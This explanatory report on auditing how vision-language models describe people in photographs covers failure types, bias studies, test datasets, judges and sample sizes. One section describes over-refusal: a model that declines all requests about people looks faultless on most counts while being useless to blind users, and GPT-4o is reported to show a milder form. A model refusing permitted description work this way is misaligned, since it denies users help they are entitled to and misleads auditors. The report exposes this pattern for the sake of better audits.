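Researchers can examine the internal activity of some models instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions included traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the language model could infer from context. A developer could try the same method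 on a model that is shown photographs, to find out whether it has already classified someone as a woman when it writes "a person".

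## Auditing what the model says

Anyone who can use a model can audit its answers, even though outsiders usually can't examine its internal activity. The auditor sends the model photographs and requests, then counts how often its answers break the rule. The results depend on what the auditor counts, whom the photographs show and who judges the answers.

### Five failures to count separately

A model can fail in five ways when it describes a person. The examples below use the photograph of Leela Marsh at the public meeting.

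| Failure | Example | What a judge needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "She has long blonde hair" | The image or, for identity, Marsh's own account |
| Ungrounded | "She is in poor health" | The image and everything the user supplied |
| Irrelevant | Mentions her wheelchair when an employer asks whether she would stay calm | The request |
| Wrongly withheld | Declines to tell a blind subscriber what she looks like | The request and the written rule |
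| Unequal | Gives her skin colour but not that of white speakers in similar pictures | Answers about many people |

An ungrounded statement can be true. If Marsh is ill, an auditor who checks only facts will count "in poor health" as a success, even though the model guessed. Auditors can detect inequality only by comparing many answers, each of which may be accurate.

Auditors should report wrong, ungrounded and irrelevant statements as a share of the descriptions the model gives, and withheld answers as a share of the requests it should have answered.

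A single score would hide these differences, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues found in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022). They tried to measure how captions portray some social groups less favourably than others, using five kinds of harm: denying people the chance to identify themselves, presenting the link between looks and a social group as natural, stereotyping, failing to recognise people or their belongings, and demeaning them. They devised several measures for each kind and tried them on VinVL, then one of the best captioning systems.

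On 17,360 COCO images, 65% of VinVL's captions contained at least one word that the image's labels did not support. The researchers counted words for things no picture can show, such as a mood, words more specific than the labels, and words for things that weren't there. They call 65% an upper bound, because the method also counted harmless choices such as "street" where an annotator had written "road".

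They estimated that none of the same captions contained a demeaning word, counting a word only if its most common meaning was on a list of demeaning terms. When they counted a word if any of its meanings was on the list, the figure rose to 977 captions. By the stricter method, the human captions for 58 of these images included a demeaning word. VinVL probably did better than people because its captions were blander and more repetitive.

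A developer could therefore report either that most of VinVL's captions were faulty or that none was demeaning, but averaging the two figures wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix. Wang and colleagues also found an inequality that neither figure captures. After controlling for the size and position of objects in the picture, they found that VinVL mentioned a visible tie less often when the main person looked female.

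### Who labels the people in the test images

To compare groups, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. Either observers or the people in the photographs can supply that information.

For *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta (2023) hired trained annotators in six countries to label people in existing images. The annotators recorded perceived skin tone, age group and gender presentation, but not race, which the researchers did not consider visually salient. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, and each had to choose at least two neighbouring tones on Ellis Monk's scale. The researchers would have preferred people's own descriptions but could not get them for existing photographs.

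By contrast, Meta built Casual Conversations from recordings of participants who stated their own age and gender. Sony AI went further with FHIBE, which it built from photographs that people submitted of themselves (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*).

| | FACET | Casual Conversations, version 2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32,000 images of 50,000 people | About 26,000 videos of 5,567 people | 10,318 images of 1,981 people |
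| Gender | Annotators' perception | Participants' own answer | Participants' own pronouns |
| Race or ancestry | Not recorded | Not recorded | Participants' own ancestry |
| Consent from the people shown | No | Yes | Yes, and they can withdraw it |
| Typical picture | Varied scenes | Head and shoulders, mostly indoors | Varied scenes, often the whole body |

An audit needs both people's self-reported gender and observers' labels. Self-reports show whether a model was wrong to write "she". Observers' labels are better for detecting unequal treatment, because the model has only a person's looks to go on, however that person identifies. But observers' labels can leave a group too small to study. FACET's annotators, for example, placed only 95 of its 50,000 people outside the gender binary.

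Researchers who ask people for their own labels can also ask for their consent. Sony's participants agreed to specific uses of their images and sensitive data. They can withdraw at any time without losing their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not consented, and staff then checked each picture.

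These protections limit what an auditor can test. Sony asked participants about disability, pregnancy, height and weight but published only overall figures, so auditors cannot use FHIBE to check whether a model describes disabled people less accurately. Its terms forbid trying to re-identify anyone, which probably rules out using it to test whether a model names strangers.

Collecting images with consent is also expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and roughly $450,000 in fixed costs for checking, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image it published, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

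Two test sets can give opposite results. Software that detects people in images worked better on people with lighter skin in FACET, but better on people with darker skin in FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to other differences between the pictures, such as whether people were lying down or hugging someone. When they examined only pictures where most of the body was visible, one detector showed no significant difference by skin tone.

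### Changing only the person

Counterfactual pairs remove such differences because only the person changes. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used an image generator to create PAIRS, a set of 50 scenes, each with four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The scenes were deliberately ambiguous, so that someone in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse.

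The researchers tested four open models from 2023. All four were more likely to assign men to jobs that men dominate and women to jobs that women dominate. Three tended to assign white people higher social status, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. When the researchers asked whether a person was, for instance, a burglar or a homeowner, no model's answers differed significantly between Black and white people.

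Open requests produced a different result. When the researchers asked for descriptions, stories and keywords about a Black man and a white woman in orange prison jumpsuits, all four models associated only the man with crime. Across ten scenes, the models often used words such as "Black" or "African-American" for Black people but did not call white people white. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have missed both patterns.

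In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used one of Google's image models to alter only the face, producing ten versions of each photograph that covered five races and two genders. In a quality check, 97.9% of the 480 edited images showed the intended race and gender.

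The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose which person seemed to earn more, be better educated or be more comfortable to approach. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the images, and kept only consistent answers. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. They often judged Black women to be the lower earners, regardless of whom they were compared with.

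In another task, the models recommended a salary after reading a short biography and seeing a portrait. Changing only the face could change the recommendation. The size and direction of the change varied between models and occupations, and the largest gaps were for chief executives.

These tests show that models use a person's face when a question forces them to judge that person, but they do not cover ordinary descriptions. An auditor can adapt the design by asking for alt text for each version of the image. Either both descriptions should mention skin or neither should, and if both do, they should differ in the colour they give, such as "pale" or "dark brown".

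Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs. In 82, the model mentions skin colour for both versions or for neither. In 14, it mentions only darker skin, and in 4, it mentions only lighter skin. The 82 matching pairs show no preference. If the model treated the two versions alike, the other 18 should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

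Edited and generated images have their own weaknesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may also change someone's apparent age, expression, hair or collar. Because the clothes stay the same, the image pairs can't show how a model responds to a turban or a sari. Fraser and Kiritchenko had to prompt their generator with phrases like "a Black woman", so their images contain the cues it associates with those words. Real people vary more. An invented person can't say how they identify, so no counterfactual pair can show whether an identity claim is wrong.

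### What audits have found

Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026), in *How LLMs See People*, asked two models to describe photographs of celebrities in detail, without assuming anything that was not visible. They collected 1,000 free-form descriptions from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and 300 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, then counted the words and grouped those that tended to occur together.

"Woman" and "man" were among Llama's three most frequent words, along with "hair". Qwen seldom used gendered words and mostly described hair, posture, clothing and accessories. When the researchers asked it directly about a person's gender, it often gave an answer such as "appears to be male", listed the cues and warned that they might not be conclusive. Qwen therefore came close to the default recommended earlier for gender, while Llama stated gender under the same instruction. Scars, tattoos and birthmarks were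 not a theme in either model's output.

The word counts combined everyone in the photographs, so they cannot show whether the models used those words more often for some people than for others. The models may also have recognised some of the celebrities, and newer models have since replaced both.

Tests of older models show what an auditor should look for. Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose among 16 descriptions related to gender. It chose a neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". A model that describes images with the same bias would often write "a person" for a man but "a woman" for a woman. CLIP also often got the gender of long-haired men wrong. BLIP-2, an early model that answers questions about images, sometimes gave "because she is a woman" as the reason someone was likeable.

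The most alarming figures concern skin tone. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) had several versions of CLIP and BLIP-2 match faces from the Casual Conversations dataset to a list of about 1,000 labels, mostly for objects and animals. They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels were for primates, pigs or cockroaches. On average, results were harmful for 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%.

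The researchers forced the models to rank labels for tightly cropped faces, and few of the labels suited a person, so these rates don't measure how often a model would insult someone in a description. The gap between skin tones still matters because some models that write descriptions use CLIP to process images. BLIP-2 outperformed CLIP on standard vision tests, but its gap between skin tones was proportionally larger, so an auditor can't assume that a more capable model treats groups more equally.

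The pattern for gender depended on the model, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of the women and 45.7% of the men.

Counting words can also reveal stereotypes that nobody thought to put on a list. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reports which words were distinctive in models' output for each group. For images of thin Latino people, the distinctive words from one version of LLaVA included "aggressive" and "criminal". For thin Black people, the only distinctive word from another model, InstructBLIP, was "basketball". A filter for offensive language would not catch "basketball", and the word would be accurate if the person were holding one.

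GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most capable models in these studies, but they were forced to make judgements rather than asked to describe images. The disability audit by Panda and colleagues examined descriptions from recent models, but it stated the disability in the prompt rather than showing it in the picture. None of these studies measures how often a leading model of late 2026 would mention a stranger's race unprompted in alt text.

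### Choosing the judges

Developers often score descriptions automatically, for instance by their similarity to human captions. Kapur and Kreiss (2024) found that such scores correlate more strongly with sighted people's ratings than with those of blind and low-vision people. A developer who chooses models by these scores may therefore be optimising for sighted readers, who can already see the picture.

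Other metrics, such as CLIPScore, need no human description. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a text matches an image. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports experiments with blind and low-vision participants showing that such metrics don't account for the fit between a description and its context, which these readers value. CLIPScore would give the same description of Marsh the same score whether it appeared in a story about the clinic or in a guide to choosing a wheelchair. Because the score comes from CLIP, CLIP's gender associations may affect it too.

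Blind readers are the best judges of whether a description is relevant or leaves out something they need. A strong language model's standard of good writing can't easily replace their judgement. In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025), participants did not consistently prefer descriptions that GPT-4o had refined. The researchers used the participants' preferences to train a new automatic metric.

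But a blind reader often can't tell whether a confident description is false. *ContextRef* (2023) notes that sighted people, too, can judge whether a description is truthful only after seeing the image. Someone who can see the image should therefore check the description's visual details against it, and someone from the group depicted should judge whether the wording demeans them. Only the person depicted is a good judge of a claim about their own identity, and a dataset like FHIBE records some of their answers in advance.

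Model graders can grade far more answers than people can, but they may disagree with each other as widely as the two graders in *Safe-LLaVA* did over refusals. People should check a sample of the grades, as in training, and in an audit that sample should cover every group and language. High average agreement with people is not enough, because a grader that misses race words only in Hindi would make the model look better in Hindi than it is.

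A judge can decide some questions from the text alone, such as whether a description contains a race word. Hiding the image then prevents the judge's own impression of the person from influencing the count.

### How many images an audit needs

Suppose a model states race for 60 of 200 Black people and 10 of 200 white people in comparable pictures. The rates are 30% and 5%, so the mention ratio is

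(60/200) / (10/200) = 6

An audit should report both the ratio between groups and the difference in percentage points, because a ratio alone can make a rare event look common. In the human-written captions for COCO, race words appeared 18 times as often for people who looked Black as for people who looked white, but the difference was only about half a percentage point.

The ratio of 6 is also uncertain. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.2 to 11.4. The model almost certainly treats the groups unequally, but the audit can't show whether the difference is threefold or tenfold.

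Smaller differences require many more images. If the true failure rates for two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 reflects two common choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups do not differ (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference if it exists (80% power). For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 683. A slightly more exact version gives 686, so an auditor should plan for about 690 people per group. Telling 10% from 11% would take nearly 15,000 per group.

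These numbers rule out many comparisons. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE's participants into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. Several images of one person also provide less information than the same number of images of different people, because the model may repeat the same mistake. FHIBE has about six images for each person who submitted photographs.

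Comparing many groups creates false alarms. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so an auditor who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect about two apparent differences even if the model treats everyone alike. Xiang and colleagues guarded against this by dividing 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, the threshold would be about 0.1% each. The stricter test makes false alarms rarer but requires more images to detect a real difference.

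Even if an auditor sees no failures in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A service that describes a million people a day could pass this test and still make 10,000 mistakes a day. In general, when no failures occur in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that a failure such as calling someone an animal happens less than once in 100,000 descriptions, an auditor would need about 300,000 trials without one.

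### Passing by refusing

An audit might include 1,000 requests about people. The model should answer 700 of them and decline the other 300, which ask it to name strangers or judge their character. Model A refuses all 1,000, while Model B usually answers or declines correctly but makes mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong descriptions | 0 | 28 |
| Ungrounded answers | 0 | 35 |
| Irrelevant details | 0 | 20 |
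| Wrongly withheld answers | 700 | 14 |
| Gap between groups in mentions of skin colour | 0 points | 2 points |

Model A looks perfect on four of the five counts, although it is useless to a blind reader. If the auditor had sent only the 300 forbidden requests, as companies often do in published safety tests, Model A would have scored perfectly on everything. GPT-4o showed a milder version of the same problem in the disability audit.

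Researchers can also hide refusals by leaving them out of the analysis. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their comparisons between faces, mostly because a model had refused. They checked whether this affected some groups more than others, and found only modest differences by race overall but larger ones when the question was about safety. Discarding refusals was reasonable for studying which face a model prefers, but in an audit of descriptions it would remove one of the failures the auditor is trying to count.

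A model may also refuse only in some settings, so the auditor should test every purpose the model serves in every language it supports. Suppose a model serves five purposes, such as alt text, conversation with blind users and archive tags, in ten languages. With 100 requests for each combination, the audit has 5,000 requests. If the model refuses every question blind users ask in Turkish but answers everything else, its overall refusal rate is only 2%. The auditor can find this problem by calculating the refusal rate for each combination.

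Total refusal is easy to detect with 100 requests, but a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 15% isn't. An auditor with a limited budget can therefore test every combination with a small sample, then collect larger samples wherever a result looks suspicious. The larger samples should consist of new requests, because chance partly determined which results looked suspicious.

The requests should include some that look similar but call for different answers. For example, a model should describe Marsh's wheelchair to a blind subscriber but leave it out for an employer. A model that always or never mentions the wheelchair would get only one of these right, so the pair tests whether the model adapts its answer to the purpose of the request.

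### What an audit report should publish

Other people should be able to repeat an audit and dispute its conclusions. For that, they need:

- the written rule, the exact version of the model, the date, the system prompt and any other settings
- every request in its original language, with any page text that accompanied the image
- the source of the images, who labelled the people in them and whether those people consented
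- the number of failures of each kind and the number of chances to fail, for each group, purpose and language, with confidence intervals
- refusals as a separate count
- who the judges were, how often they agreed, and how closely any model grader matched them
- every comparison the auditor made, including those that found no difference
- who paid for the audit and whether the developer could change the report.

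Documentation for the images can follow an existing format. Sony's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) names its writers and reviewers, gives the date of the last update and explains why the company created the image set.

Auditors should not publish all their test images, because a developer could train a model on them and improve its score without improving its descriptions. They can publish a representative sample, keep the rest for the next audit, and give other researchers supervised access to the unpublished images. They should also withhold results for groups so small that readers could identify their members, and state which results they have withheld.
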